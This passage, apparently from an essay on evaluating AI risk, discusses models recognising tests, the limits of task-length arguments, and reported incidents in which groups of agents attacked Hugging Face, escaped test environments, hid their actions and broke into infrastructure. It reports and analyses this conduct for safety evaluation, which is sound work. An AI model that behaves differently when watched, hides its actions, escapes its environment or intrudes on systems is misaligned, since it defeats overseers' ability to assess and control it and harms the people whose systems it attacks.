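Some models also recognise tests. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test, traded timidly and came 12th. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent in the British case seems to have taken real developers for part of the exercise. An agent's belief that it is being tested weakens the evidence in both directions. If it thinks its victims are fictional, it may do things it would never do to real people, so the incident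 may make it look more dangerous than it is. If it suspects a trap, it may behave better than usual, or play so cautiously that its score hides what it can do. Fable 5.2's ranking is therefore weak evidence of how it would run a real business, and no evidence of how it would run one it believed to be real.

### Task length as a warning sign

Before these incidents, evaluators often judged how dangerous a model was partly by the length of the tasks it could finish. METR did this in 2025 for GPT-5 and for its successor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 50% time horizons were under three hours. The inference runs roughly as follows:

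1. Automating AI research, or surviving and spreading outside anyone's control, takes long and difficult work.
2. The model usually fails at tasks that take a person more than a few hours.
3. So the model probably can't do either.

This argument was sensible for those models, and METR didn't rest its conclusion on the horizon alone. But the argument can fail in several ways. One is that the horizon comes mostly from software tasks, and a model may be much better at something else. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on their benchmark although it was bad at software engineering. A model like that could be more capable in security or trading than one would expect from its programming results.

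The horizon also describes one agent working alone, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together. If 700 agents had all worked for the roughly 17 hours from when the most agents were joining until most of the organisers stopped, they would have put in some 12,000 hours, or about six years of work for one person. Much of that work was duplicated or wasted, so six years overstates what they achieved, but measuring any one agent would have greatly understated it.

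If a takeover takes long work, an agent that can't do long work can't take over, but an agent that can do long work might still be unable to. Now that METR has measured horizons of about a work week, step 2 is no longer true of the best models, so the argument no longer settles whether they could take over. Evaluators need other evidence to tell whether a model that programs very well is also a threat.

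METR has since collected a different kind of evidence, which uses what AI agents have already done to infer what they might do. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of which involved getting out of test environments or hiding what they had done. This evidence is limited because companies can only report what they noticed. A count of 44 could mean that misconduct is rare or that monitoring is poor, and OpenAI's experience two months later suggests that monitoring was part of the problem.

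In its account of the July attack, OpenAI treats length as a warning sign in a different sense, that of how long an agent keeps trying. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. On this view, the danger would fall if developers removed one of the three conditions. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure in these tests could drop more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

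The part about persistence is plausible. Suppose an agent stuck on a task has a 1% chance each hour of trying something forbidden. The risk is about 2% if it gives up after two hours and about 33% if it keeps going for forty, even though its character hasn't changed. Developers can't easily remove persistence, because long tasks depend on it, and OpenAI calls it valuable.

The word "rare" is harder to accept, because impossible requests are part of office work, as the discussion of OpenAI's internal time horizons showed, and more agents now work alongside others. The 100-fold drop is encouraging for customers, but it doesn't cover the research models that developers run without those protections, and those models did most of the damage in July. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get.

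The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evading oversight as well as long-term planning among the abilities that loss of control would require, and it also considers a system's access and permissions. An evaluator who applies this list infers that a system without these abilities is unlikely to end up outside human control. This approach is better than relying on task length alone, because it considers planning, concealment and the system's surroundings separately.

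But the July attack doesn't fit the list well. The agents carried out a large operation even though none of them had a long-term plan, and they went undiscovered for days even though they made little effort to avoid human attention. A group can make up for abilities its members lack, and agents need less stealth when their overseers are careless. An evaluator who tests models one at a time for each ability could therefore pass every model involved in an incident like this one.

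The agents did not get anywhere near lasting control, so the incidents do not show that lasting control is possible without the listed abilities. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut the agents out within days of their first success. Against an opponent that was already looking for them, the agents would have needed skill at staying hidden, and neither incident shows that they have it.
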